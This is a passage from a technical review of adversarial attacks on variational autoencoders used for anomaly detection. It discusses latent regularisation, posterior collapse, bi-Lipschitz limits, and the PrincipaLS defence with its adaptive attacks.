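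| Saseendran and colleagues | House numbers | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Saseendran and colleagues | Portraits | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Saseendran and colleagues found that the total-correlation penalty helped on every dataset, but Kuzina and colleagues found no consistent improvement. When they limited the attack to a change of 0.1 per pixel, the β-TCVAE was no better than the plain VAE on any of their three datasets.

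The two studies disagree most on Fashion-MNIST, where regularisation reduced the similarity in one and increased it in the other. The reduction was 0.05 to 0.06, with reported uncertainties of about 0.03 for each model, so chance may explain some of it. The studies also used different attacks and different networks, convolutional in one and fully connected in the other. Neither set of experiments separates these possible causes. It seems that stronger regularisation often gives a moderate benefit, but that an engineer cannot rely on it for a new dataset.

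The benefit of stronger regularisation is also hard to see in classifiers trained on the latent codes. When Kuzina and colleagues attacked such classifiers directly, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, accuracy on MNIST fell to 0.08 for the plain VAE, 0.11 for the β-VAE and 0.05 for the β-TCVAE. On Fashion-MNIST it fell to zero for all three. Willetts and colleagues reported better results, but their attack tried to match a particular target code, which is harder than changing the classifier's decision in any way possible. This suggests that detectors with a latent score should be tested with an attack on the score itself.

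Kuzina and colleagues proposed a different defence that does not change training. After encoding an image, it runs a random search called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which favours codes that are probable under the prior and reconstruct the received image well. On attacked MNIST digits, this raised the similarity from 0.36 to 0.76. But the classifier's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 0.90 to 0.76, and on coloured digits from 1.00 to 0.42.

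This defence carries another risk for anomaly detection. It searches for a code that fits whatever image it receives, and on MNIST this reduced the reconstruction error from 579 to 478. The search could reduce the errors of anomalies too, which would make them harder to detect.

### Attacking a deep hierarchical VAE

Kuzina and colleagues also tested whether a deep hierarchy protects a model by itself. They attacked NVAE, trained on celebrity portraits, using 15 originals and 3 targets. They matched only the highest layers of the code, assuming that these describe general features and the lower ones describe details.

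When the attack matched the top two layers, the altered portraits looked almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.97 to the originals. Their reconstructions had a similarity of 0.65 to the target's reconstruction and only 0.25 to the original's, and they showed features of the target such as the direction of the face, the hairstyle and the smile. Matching the top eight layers worked less well, with similarities of 0.42 to the target's reconstruction and 0.46 to the original's, perhaps because the attacker had to satisfy more conditions with the same small change.

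This was the only experiment in the three main studies that included anomaly scores. The score is a version of the negative VAE objective in which the model takes the lowest k layers of the code from its prior instead of from the encoder. With k = 0 this is the usual score, and a higher k makes the score depend more on the general features. For every k, the altered portraits scored higher than both the originals and the targets.

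A detector might therefore notice this attack even though the reconstruction looks convincing. That fits with the reconstruction error rising when an attacker gives an image the code of something else. But the originals were ordinary portraits, so a high score here would be a false alarm. The attack was also not designed to keep the score low, and an attacker who included the score in the objective might evade detection more easily. Kuzina and colleagues did not set a threshold or calculate an AUROC.

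Changing the hierarchy may help more than adding layers. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) introduces DCT-VAE, which adds a context based on the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image by its spatial frequencies. In latent attacks on 50 test images per dataset, DCT-VAE's reconstructions generally changed less than those of VDVAE, another deep hierarchical model. The advantage was largest on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attack covered two layers.

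### Altering the code itself

Lu and Chen considered an attacker who never touches the input. In their scenario, one device encodes an image and sends the code to another device, which decodes it. The attacker intercepts the code and changes it by at most ε:

$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert z-z_0\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\lVert h(z)-t\rVert^2$$

Here z₀ is the original code, h is the decoder and t is the image the attacker wants the decoder to produce. The main comparisons used a completely black target and ten steps of PGD to search for the adversarial code.

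Lu and Chen scored the quality of the decoded images at each attack strength, ε. One of their measures was LPIPS, which uses a trained network to estimate how different two images look to a person. They plotted LPIPS against ε and calculated the area between the curve and a fixed limit above it. A larger area means the images deteriorated less. The table gives the results for β-TCVAEs trained on MNIST, along with the area for SSIM, another measure of similarity.

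| β | LPIPS area | SSIM area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0209 | 0.0843 |
| 5 | 0.0208 | 0.0848 |
| 10 | 0.0203 | 0.0833 |
| 30 | 0.0196 | 0.0813 |
| 50 | 0.0179 | 0.0744 |

Lu and Chen conclude that stronger disentanglement damages robustness to changes in the code. The trend is fairly consistent, but robustness hardly changes until β is above 10. The size of the effect also depends on the chosen limit, which was 0.06 for LPIPS. From β = 1 to β = 50, the area fell by 14%. If ε ran from 0 to 1, as in their other MNIST experiments, raising the limit to 0.15 would add 0.09 to both areas and reduce the fall to about 3%. Also, β measures the strength of the penalty, not the disentanglement it achieves, and Willetts and colleagues found no simple link between the disentanglement achieved and robustness.

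Lu and Chen also compared VAEs with deterministic autoencoders, whose encoders output a single code without noise. Each pair used the same network and the same term for matching the codes to a prior, so both versions had a regularised latent space. The deterministic version did better in all twelve comparisons, which covered three datasets, two kinds of prior matching and two image measures. On MNIST, the LPIPS area rose from 0.043 with the VAE to 0.049 with the deterministic version. On portraits, the gain was about 1% or less.

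These small differences need replication. In an earlier test, apparently with the same attack and limits, one of the VAEs had an LPIPS area of 0.129 on MNIST instead of 0.043. The models or attack strengths may have differed, but a difference of 0.006 is hard to interpret when two tests of the same design gave results that differed threefold.

### How the encoder and decoder can change in opposite directions

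An attack on the input reaches the decoder through the encoder, whereas an attack on the latent code bypasses the encoder. Regularisation can therefore make the same model more robust to one attack and less robust to the other. The table illustrates this with invented figures for two models.

| | Weakly regularised | Strongly regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder stretches a change by | 4 | 1 |
| Decoder stretches a change by | 2 | 5 |
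| Change in the image after altering the input by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Change in the image after altering the code by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The strongly regularised model is safer against changes to the input and more fragile against changes to the code.

A real VAE could plausibly behave this way because more noise in the codes leads to smaller differences between the images' means. If the codes of the whole dataset follow a standard Gaussian, their variance in each dimension is 1, and this is the sum of the variance of the means and the variance of the noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the means have one of 0.995, but when the noise rises to 0.8, theirs falls to 0.6. A step of 0.3 in the code then covers half a standard deviation of the means instead of less than a third, so it passes more of the images that the decoder has to tell apart. This could explain both the decline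 at high β and the small advantage of deterministic encoders, which add no noise.

The effect may not always go in this direction, because more noise can also make the decoder smoother. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a stronger KL penalty can make a latent space less sensitive to errors that arise when a diffusion model generates codes, but that it also blurs reconstructions. Its method instead lets the noise vary with the decoder's local sensitivity. This does not contradict Lu and Chen's result, because no attacker chooses these errors and the penalty applies to the whole KL term rather than only the total correlation. But it suggests that their result may not hold for every kind of regularisation.

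For most anomaly detectors, attacks on the input matter more than attacks on the latent code, because the encoder and decoder run on the same machine and an outsider cannot reach the code. Lu and Chen's attacker becomes relevant if a remote sensor sends only codes to a central detector. That detector has no original image to compare with the reconstruction, so it would have to rely on a latent score, and an attacker who can rewrite the code can replace it with a normal one.

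### Combining regularisation with adversarial training

The deterministic autoencoder of Saseendran and colleagues did much better than the regularised VAEs in their comparison. It matches its codes to a prior of several Gaussian clusters, so that similar images lie close together and different ones further apart. Adding noise to the codes during training encourages a smooth decoder.

The adversarial part alters each training image with a single gradient step that moves its code as far as possible. Training then pulls the altered images' codes towards the same clusters. A further term makes the code of each altered image correlate with the code of its original, because an altered image could otherwise land in the wrong cluster while the overall distribution still looked right.

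Saseendran and colleagues added these parts one at a time on MNIST. The table shows how similar the reconstruction remained when the attacker could change the input by a length of 1, 3 or 5. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images look more like real ones.

| Model | 1 | 3 | 5 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 43.2 |
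| β-TCVAE | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 45.6 |
| Deterministic, cluster prior only | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 38.9 |
| With altered images | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 40.2 |
| With altered images paired to originals | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 39.4 |

The cluster prior alone gave about the same robustness as the total-correlation penalty, with better images. Most of the remaining gain came from adversarial training. At a length of 3, the prior added 0.10 over the plain VAE, and adversarial training added another 0.45. The full model also did better than the Lipschitz-VAE of Barrett and colleagues, which reached 0.41 at that length, although that model was designed to provide a guarantee.

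The full model's codes were also more useful under attack. After a change of length 1, the accuracy of a digit classifier trained on the codes fell from 92% to 59% for the plain VAE and from 93% to 61% for the β-TCVAE, but only from 96% to 92% for the full model. On house numbers, it fell from 71% to 59% for the full model and from 62% to 26% for the plain VAE.

These attacks tried to match a target's code or damage the reconstruction, and the training had prepared the model for something similar. Saseendran and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to new attacks. They also caution against comparing attack losses between models whose codes have different scales. This applies to ordinary distances between codes, such as their own attack loss, and to the Wasserstein distance in one of Willetts and colleagues' attacks. The KL divergence stays the same when the codes and their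 noise grow by the same factor, but changes when only the noise grows.

Newer work has focused on stronger attacks and adversarial training rather than repeating the comparison across values of β. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested their GRILL attack on NVAE with the Monte Carlo defence in place, and it caused up to 102% more distortion than the strongest earlier attack. The defence still reduced the overall distortion, but by less than tests with older attacks had suggested. These experiments included neither a plain VAE nor a range of β values, so they do not settle whether regularisation helps.

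*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies adversarial training to a pre-trained VAE, with an extra term that keeps the latent space close to the original. It reports that this improves both image quality and robustness. This result supports Saseendran and colleagues' claim that a robust autoencoder does not have to produce worse images.

The experiments did not test the models on anomalies, which is necessary for judging them as anomaly detectors. The adversarial training in these models teaches the encoder to give an altered image nearly the same code as its original, but only for the kinds of images in the training data. Lo and colleagues found that training a detector on altered normal digits made it easier to evade by altering only the anomalies. Saseendran and colleagues' model might have the same weakness, and testing whether it reconstructs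 normal digits stably would not detect it.

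## How latent regularisation can hide anomalies

An encoder that hardly responds to an attacker's changes may also hardly respond to anomalies. A strong penalty can make the encoder ignore whole features of the input, so anomalies that differ from normal data only in those features get normal codes. An attacker can also use the prior to learn in advance what normal codes look like. Where the codes fit the prior badly, the decoder's output is arbitrary. The evidence for these weaknesses is uneven, and most of it comes from tests without an attacker.

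### Features missing from the code

In posterior collapse, a VAE's encoder outputs the prior for some or all of the numbers in the code, whatever the input. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) links it to decoders so flexible that they don't need the code. Complete collapse is easy to notice because every reconstruction looks the same. Partial collapse is more dangerous for a detector because the model still reconstructs all but a few features of the input.

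Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, solved the linear VAE exactly, so we can follow a single feature through it. The solution depends on the decoder variance σ², the amount of random variation that the model expects around each reconstruction. A larger σ² makes reconstruction errors cheaper, and multiplying the latent penalty by β has the same effect on the trained network as multiplying σ² by β. For a feature with variance 1 in normal data, and v = βσ² below 1, the encoder has

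$$\text{slope}=\sqrt{1-v},\qquad \text{noise}=\sqrt{v}$$

The slope is how far the code's mean moves when the feature changes by one unit. The table shows an anomaly 6 units from the normal average, with σ² = 0.01.

| | β = 1 | β = 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.995 | 0.2 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Mean code of the anomaly | 5.97 | 1.2 |
| Distance from the normal average, in noise widths | 60 | 1.2 |
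| The same distance, in standard deviations of the normal mean codes | 6 | 6 |
| Reconstructed value | 5.94 | 0.24 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.06 | 5.76 |

Whether the detector still finds the anomaly depends on how it scores the code. If it draws a random code and measures the distance from zero, the AUROC for anomalies like this one falls from almost 1 to 0.68. If it uses the mean code and the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC does not fall, because the codes of normal inputs have shrunk by the same factor. At β = 100 the slope reaches zero, and the detector cannot find the anomaly with any score computed from the code.

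In a longer code, normal variation in other dimensions can also hide an anomaly. If the code has 19 other dimensions that the penalty has barely affected, and the score is half the squared length of the mean code, those dimensions make the score vary by about 3 among normal inputs. The anomaly adds 17.8 to the score at β = 1 but only 0.7 at β = 96, which is too little to stand out from that variation. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem too, because it rescales each dimension.

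The source of the threshold matters just as much to an attacker. If the operator sets it at three standard deviations of the mean codes of normal data, the attacker has to move the anomaly 3 units towards normal at either value of β. If the operator takes the threshold from the prior and flags mean codes beyond ±2.81, the attacker has to move the anomaly 3.2 units at β = 1 and not at all at β = 96.

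### Which features disappear first

Wang and Ziyin show in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) that a linear VAE drops a feature once βσ² reaches that feature's variance in normal data. With σ² = 0.1, the model drops a feature with variance 0.25 at β = 2.5, one with variance 1 at β = 10, and one with variance 4 at β = 40. They trace the collapse to the part of the penalty that pulls the means towards zero. The collapse also happens when they fix the noise at the prior's level.

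By this rule, the code does not represent a feature that never varies in normal data, however small β is. If every normal part is unscratched, the linear encoder does not encode scratches, so a code that misses a scratch is poor evidence of excessive regularisation. The penalty removes information about features that do vary among normal inputs, so it hides anomalies with extreme values or unusual combinations of those features.

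β alone does not determine how much disappears. Lucas and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is not solely to blame, because in the linear case the same collapse occurs when training maximises the exact likelihood. A VAE with β = 1 and a decoder variance set too high can collapse as badly as one with a high β. Training the decoder variance along with the network helps it to escape, although Wang and Ziyin show that this does not always prevent collapse.

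Nonlinear VAEs seem to have a similar threshold. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, predict complete collapse when the decoder variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. They trained networks with four-number codes on artificial data whose largest variance was 1. As the decoder variance reached 1, the KL divergence fell to zero and the noise in all four numbers rose to the prior's level. They report that results on real images also agree with the prediction. However, the criterion is about whether the collapsed solution is stable, and a nonlinear network may have a better solution even when it is.

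### Worse detection without an attack

The best evidence that collapse harms detection comes from hierarchical VAEs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*, study a score that compares two versions of the lower layers of the code. The encoder infers one version from the image, and the model predicts the other from the layers above layer k. The score is approximately

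$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z_{>k}|x)}\left[D_{KL}\left(p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,\|\,q(z_{\le k}|z_{>k},x)\right)\right]$$

For a model trained on clothing, the upper layers should predict the lower ones well for a shirt and badly for a handwritten digit. If the upper layers have collapsed, they hold no information about the image, so the prediction is equally generic for both. The two versions then disagree for the shirt as well, and the gap between the shirt's score and the digit's shrinks.

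Li, Wang and colleagues changed the training so that the upper layers had to reconstruct the image without the lower ones. The table compares this model with an ordinary hierarchical VAE of the same structure. Both models use a weighted combination of the scores from different layers.

| Normal data | OOD images | Ordinary model, AUROC | Less collapsed model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Japanese characters | 0.864 | 0.950 |
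| Clothing | Letters in varied fonts | 0.853 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity portraits | 0.398 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 0.401 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 0.452 | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other photographs of faces | 0.425 | 0.830 |

The ordinary model is worse than guessing on all four CIFAR-10 comparisons. Reduced collapse is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the new training also teaches the model to make the predictions that the score uses, which may account for some of the gain.

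A code can also lose information because it is too small. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, kept the total number of latent dimensions fixed and varied the ratio between the sizes of successive layers. When each layer was a tenth the size of the one below, a three-layer code had 202, 20 and 2 dimensions, and images decoded from the top layer were hardly informative. Tuning the ratio improved OOD detection, and the best ratio for one training set worked across different kinds of OOD images. When a detector fails, the layer sizes are therefore worth checking as well as β.

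Classifiers have a related problem called feature collapse, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) defines as the network giving OOD inputs the same internal features as normal ones. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can discard everything else about the image. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), feature collapse makes it impossible to detect OOD inputs from high-level features, which is true if the features discard every difference between OOD and normal inputs. Classification accuracy does not reveal the problem. In an example with two crescents of points, *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks that classify equally well, although one of them has collapsed features.

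Regularisation meant to improve detection can still cause feature collapse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) finds two kinds of collapse in LogitNorm, a training method designed to help classifiers recognise OOD inputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a penalty that packs each class's features together, makes OOD detection worse. CenterLoss is the nearest parallel to a VAE's penalty, though it needs class labels and uses a separate centre for each class.

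However, tight clusters are not always harmful. In a 2022 study, Haas and colleagues rescaled every feature vector to the same length. *Don't Collapse Your Features* says this brought on collapse early and improved detection, whereas *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) says it reduced the harm from collapse. The effect of compactness probably depends on which differences between inputs the features lose.

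All of this evidence concerns unaltered inputs. It still matters for security, because an attacker who can choose among many anomalies can pick one that differs from normal data only in a feature the model ignores. But it does not show that collapse makes a particular anomaly easier to disguise, and the studies that attacked VAEs at several values of β did not measure anomaly detection.

### A distribution that the attacker knows

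Because a VAE's codes should roughly follow the prior, an attacker with the encoder but no normal data could use the prior as a target for latent matching. This advantage is small because anyone with the encoder and one normal input can compute a normal code. The prior is more useful to someone who intercepts codes on their way to a remote detector.

Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, considered such an attacker. They trained a VAE with a 200-number code on celebrity portraits and found a single vector that worked on almost any portrait. Adding it to the code makes the decoded face smile, and subtracting it removes a smile. In one version of the attack, a classifier's average confidence that the altered faces were smiling was 0.98, compared with 0.79 for ordinary reconstructions of smiling faces.

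They then asked whether the prior could expose the attack. A number drawn from a standard Gaussian lies within ±2.807 about 99.5% of the time. If the attacker adds δ to it, the probability that it falls outside is

$$P(\delta)=1-\Phi(2.807-\delta)+\Phi(-2.807-\delta)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The result is 0.04 for a shift of 1, 0.2 for a shift of 2 and 0.98 for a shift of 5.

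This test is harder to use than it appears from those figures. An unaltered code of 200 numbers has, on average, one number outside the range, and about 63% of such codes have at least one, so the detector cannot raise an alarm every time a number falls outside. An attacker can also spread a change across many numbers. A change of length 5 is obvious if it affects only one number, but spread evenly over all 200, it shifts each by 0.35, and the expected count outside the range rises only from 1 to 1.6.

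Creswell and colleagues calculated the detection probabilities by assuming that the codes fit the prior and have independent elements. They did not run the test as a detector. They also gave the latent penalty in their VAE a weight of only 0.1, so its codes may have fitted the prior poorly.

In *LatentPoison*, the defender uses the prior, but the attack is not designed to produce codes that match it. An attacker willing to replace the whole latent code could draw a new one from the prior. If normal codes follow the prior exactly, no test that uses only the code can flag these replacements more often than it flags normal codes. With a plain autoencoder, the attacker would first have to obtain some normal codes or learn their distribution.

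An attacker who moves an anomaly's code to the centre of the prior can still be detected. Codes of 200 numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian nearly all have lengths close to 14. A code of all zeros has the highest density under the prior, but it is much shorter than a typical normal code. A detector that flags only low-density codes would miss it, while one that also flags unusually short codes would catch it.

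### Gaps between the codes and the prior

Where the codes fit the prior badly, a score based on the prior can be wrong even without an attack. For example, the normal values of a one-number code might cluster around −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each cluster. The overall mean of 0 and variance of about 1 match the prior, but almost no normal codes lie near 0. An anomaly with a code of 0 therefore has a higher prior density than nearly all normal inputs, 0.40 compared with 0.24 at the cluster centres. Its Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean is also zero. The distance to the nearest normal code would reveal the anomaly, because 0 is ten standard deviations from either cluster centre.

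It is harder to hide an anomaly this way when the detector uses a reconstruction score, because the decoder's output in the gaps that Khan and Storkey describe is arbitrary and so unlikely to match that particular anomaly. Moving a normal input's code into a gap is more likely to cause a false alarm.

Bouman and Heskes found that some gaps in the latent space decode to anomalies that the autoencoder reconstructs well, such as blended digits. They did not test whether an attacker could use such gaps to hide a given anomaly. They also doubt that training an encoder to ignore small changes to normal inputs is enough to make a detector reliable.

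Raising β reduces this weakness, which comes from too little regularisation, by pulling the codes towards the prior and filling some of the gaps. But it also removes features, and too much regularisation causes collapse. There may be no setting of β that avoids both problems, particularly when the features that matter for detection vary little in normal data.

### What reconstruction error recovers

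The collapse that hides an anomaly from a latent score can increase its reconstruction error. In the linear example, the decoder reconstructs the anomaly's value of 6 as 5.94 at β = 1 and as 0.24 at β = 96. If the rest of a normal image contributes a squared error between 5 and 9, the anomaly's extra 0.004 at β = 1 is too small to detect, but its extra 33.2 at β = 96 is obvious. The squared error of normal inputs rises by less than 1 on average.

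At β = 96 the reconstruction hardly follows the input, so an attacker must change the ignored feature itself by 1.04 to lower the anomaly's error by 1. Altering the code through other features does not help, at least in this linear model. Some defences restrict the code for this reason.

If the decoder outputs the average, an anomaly with an extreme value produces a large error, but one close to the average does not. For example, a switch might always be fully up or fully down in normal images, recorded as 1 or −1. If the code no longer contains the switch's position, the decoder can do no better than output the average, 0. A switch jammed halfway then has no error, while every normal switch has an error of 1.

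Collapse also raises the reconstruction error of normal inputs, which can hide faint anomalies. With feature variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 and a decoder variance of 0.1, the squared error summed over the three features averages about 0.05 at β = 1 and 1.5 at β = 10. A faint mark that adds 0.25 to this error stands out at β = 1 but not at β = 10.

A detector that checks both the code and the reconstruction should therefore withstand collapse better than one that checks only the code. But this argument depends on the linear model and on the triangle inequality for matched codes. To test it directly, one could train otherwise identical VAEs with different β, attack each score adaptively, and compare the AUROCs before and after the attacks. Lo and colleagues made the closest comparison, but they did not vary β or test a latent score.

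### Limits on shrinking as well as stretching

A Lipschitz limit stops an encoder from stretching small changes, but allows it to shrink large differences to nothing. A two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, limit forbids both:

$$K_L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\;\le\;\lVert g(x_1)-g(x_2)\rVert\;\le\;K_U\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that the lower limit prevents feature collapse and the upper limit prevents drastic reactions to small changes.

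The lower limit would also constrain an attacker. With K_L = 0.5, an anomaly at least 6 from every normal training input has a code at least 3 from every normal code. If the attacker changes the anomaly by a distance δ, its code is still at least 0.5 × (6 − δ) from every normal code. A detector that flags codes more than 2 from the nearest normal code would therefore catch the anomaly unless the attacker changed the input by at least 2. The guarantee is much weaker for a scratched part that is only 1 from an intact one, because their codes need only be 0.5 apart.

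An autoencoder with a bottleneck can't satisfy the lower limit everywhere, because a continuous encoder that outputs fewer numbers than it receives must give some different inputs the same code. For example, the linear autoencoder trained on the diagonal gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) the same code. The limit might still hold among normal inputs, but that doesn't guarantee that it holds between a normal input and an anomaly elsewhere.

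*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that a small Lipschitz constant increases collapse, citing a theorem that, for Gaussian inputs, a smaller constant concentrates the outputs more tightly around their mean. Tighter concentration does not prove that the network loses information, because dividing every output by ten also concentrates the outputs without changing the relative distances between normal and anomalous codes. Smoothness hides an anomaly only when the network shrinks the difference that identifies the anomaly more than it shrinks normal variation.

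Engineers usually approximate two-sided limits with residual layers, which add a correction r(x) to their input. If r multiplies distances by at most 0.5, the layer x + r(x) multiplies them by between 0.5 and 1.5. Over three layers, the range widens to between 0.125 and 3.4, so the guarantee weakens with depth.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested this approach in classifiers that estimate their own uncertainty. The limits reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, and could improve OOD detection on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not significantly improve it on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a medical image dataset.

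The limits also made the classifiers less accurate on shifted data. An encoder that has to preserve every difference also preserves irrelevant ones, such as the colour of a digit, and these can mislead the classifier. A similar trade-off applies to anomaly detectors, which should ignore harmless variation in lighting but detect a discoloured part.

Charpentier and colleagues also tried adding a reconstruction term to the classifier's training. This helped slightly on MNIST but did not prevent collapse, and some features that were irrelevant to the class still disappeared completely. Training a network to reconstruct its inputs evidently does not guarantee that its code keeps the features needed to recognise an anomaly.

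*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds limits on sensitivity into the network instead of encouraging them during training. With clothing images as the normal data, it reports better detection of digits and letters than an earlier method that used a penalty. However, the best-performing network is labelled (0, 3). If the first number is the lower limit on sensitivity, that limit is zero and cannot explain the improvement.

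Both evaluations used ordinary OOD images. Neither included an attacker's search for a small change that brings an anomaly's code close to a normal one. Such a search would directly test whether the lower limit holds where detection depends on it.

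## Autoencoder detectors that restrict the latent space as a defence

If the decoder receives only codes typical of normal data, it can produce only normal-looking images. An anomaly should then have a large reconstruction error even after an attacker has altered it. Lo and colleagues used this idea to build a defence called PrincipaLS ("principal latent space"). They reasoned that a detector, unlike a classifier, can discard most of the code as long as it keeps what normal images need. When they inserted the defence into a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 36.0%, which shows how much information it discards.

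### How PrincipaLS projects a code

The encoder in these experiments turns a 32 × 32 image into a grid of 4 × 4 positions, with a vector of channels at each position. If the channels double from layer to layer, from 64 to 512, the code has 8,192 numbers, eight times as many as a greyscale image has pixels. PrincipaLS reduces this code in two steps before the decoder receives it:

1. At each position, subtract the mean vector μ_V and keep only the component along one learned direction u. This leaves 16 numbers, one per position.
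2. Treat the 16 numbers as a small map, subtract the mean map μ_S, and describe what remains as a mixture of eight learned maps, the columns of U. This leaves eight numbers.

It then reverses both steps to restore the original size. If Z is the encoder's output, with one row per position, the eight numbers c and the code Z′ that reaches the decoder are

$$c=U^{\top}\big((Z-\mu_V)u-\mu_S\big),\qquad Z'=(Uc+\mu_S)\,u^{\top}+\mu_V$$

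During training, PrincipaLS applies PCA to each batch of codes and uses the result to update running averages of the means, the direction and the maps. These averages are fixed at test time, so an altered image cannot change them.

Suppose each position has only two channels, the means are zero and u is (0.8, 0.6). A vector (0.8, 0.6) from a normal image has a component of 1 along u. If an attack moves it to (0.74, 0.68), the component is still 1, so the first step removes the change. If the attack moves it to (0.88, 0.66), the component becomes 1.1 and the first step keeps the change. The second step may still reduce it. If a neighbouring position has a component of 1 and the two components always rise and fall together in normal images, the projection replaces both 1.1 and 1 with 1.05.

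Projecting a code of 8,192 numbers onto eight dimensions would remove about 97% of the length of a random change. But the projection is differentiable, so an attacker using PGD can follow gradients through it and concentrate on the changes that survive.

PCA restricts the direction of a code but not its distance from the mean, so it reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly in the diagonal example. PrincipaLS limits this problem with a sigmoid at the end of the encoder, which keeps every value in the code between 0 and 1.

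### What PrincipaLS gains

Lo and colleagues combined PrincipaLS with adversarial training and compared the combination with adversarial training alone. The table gives the average AUROC under attacks on both normal and anomalous images, with the same attack limits as in their benchmark.

| Dataset | PrincipaLS, no attack | PGD, adversarial training only | PGD, with PrincipaLS | Border attack, adversarial training only | Border attack, with PrincipaLS |
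|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.357 | 0.706 | 0.155 | 0.636 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.909 | 0.368 | 0.613 | 0.253 | 0.605 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.577 | 0.145 | 0.246 | 0.096 | 0.244 |
| MVTec-AD | 0.638 | 0.053 | 0.243 | 0.062 | 0.164 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.498 | 0.168 | 0.223 | 0.000 | 0.051 |

The gains on the first two datasets are large, and the detector processes images only 13% more slowly. PrincipaLS also helped when 0s and 2s together formed the normal class, raising the AUROC under PGD from 0.052 to 0.412.

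On CIFAR-10 and MVTec-AD, an AUROC of about 0.25 is an improvement, but it is still much worse than guessing, and the detector remains unusable. Its AUROC under attack was 0.235 for bottles and 0.080 for leather. These detectors were poor even before the attack because their reconstruction error did not reliably separate normal inputs from anomalies, and a defence cannot correct that.

Even on MNIST, the detector performed far below its average on some classes. Under PGD, the AUROC was 0.991 for 1s and 0.912 for 0s, but 0.469 for 2s and 0.443 for 8s. At a threshold that gives a true positive rate of 95%, the average false positive rate under attack was 80.3%, which is lower than the 91.2% for adversarial training alone but still too high for practical use.

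The benefit also depends on what the attacker can alter. When PGD altered only the anomalies, PrincipaLS made the detector slightly easier to evade on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with AUROCs of 0.881 and 0.781, compared with 0.939 and 0.788 for the undefended autoencoder. It helped on CIFAR-10, raising the AUROC from 0.332 to 0.407. PrincipaLS still undoes much of the harm that adversarial training does to this kind of detection.

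Lo and colleagues also measured how far PGD moves the latent codes, and found that they moved about a thousand times less with PrincipaLS than with other defences. Part of this difference may be due to scale, because the sigmoid bounds the latent values while the ordinary encoder's ReLU does not. PrincipaLS's AUROC on MNIST still fell from 0.973 to 0.706.

### How hard the adaptive attacks tried

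Since PGD follows gradients through the projection, even the standard test takes the defence into account. Lo and colleagues added two attacks that use further knowledge of PrincipaLS. Both keep the usual objective of raising normal errors and lowering anomalous ones, and add a second term:

- Attack A also tries to make the code before the projection match the code after it, so that the projection has nothing to remove.
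- Attack B also tries to move the projected code as far as possible from the projected code of the original image.

With Z′₀ for the projected code of the original image, the two losses are

$$L_A=y\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert-\lambda_A\lVert Z'-Z\rVert,\qquad L_B=y\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert+\lambda_B\lVert Z'-Z'_0\rVert$$

The more weight they gave to either extra term, the weaker the attack became. They conclude that PrincipaLS is not easy to break, even for an attacker with full knowledge of it.

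That conclusion is too strong, because neither extra term helps the attacker. The attacker only needs a reconstruction with the desired error, whether or not the projection changes the code. Moving a code far away may damage the reconstruction of a normal image, but for an anomaly it can work against the first term. When an adaptive attack does worse than the standard one, this mainly shows that the adaptive attack was poorly chosen.

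*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) evaluates a different kind of detector, whose defence includes random shifts. Its adaptive attack averages each gradient over ten of these shifts and follows gradients through every component. On two industrial datasets, the attack lowered most scores by 5 to 10 percentage points more than 20-step PGD did, though it was slightly weaker on a third dataset. PrincipaLS has no random component, so the same attack would not help against it, but the attacks that were used on it never beat their own baseline on any dataset.

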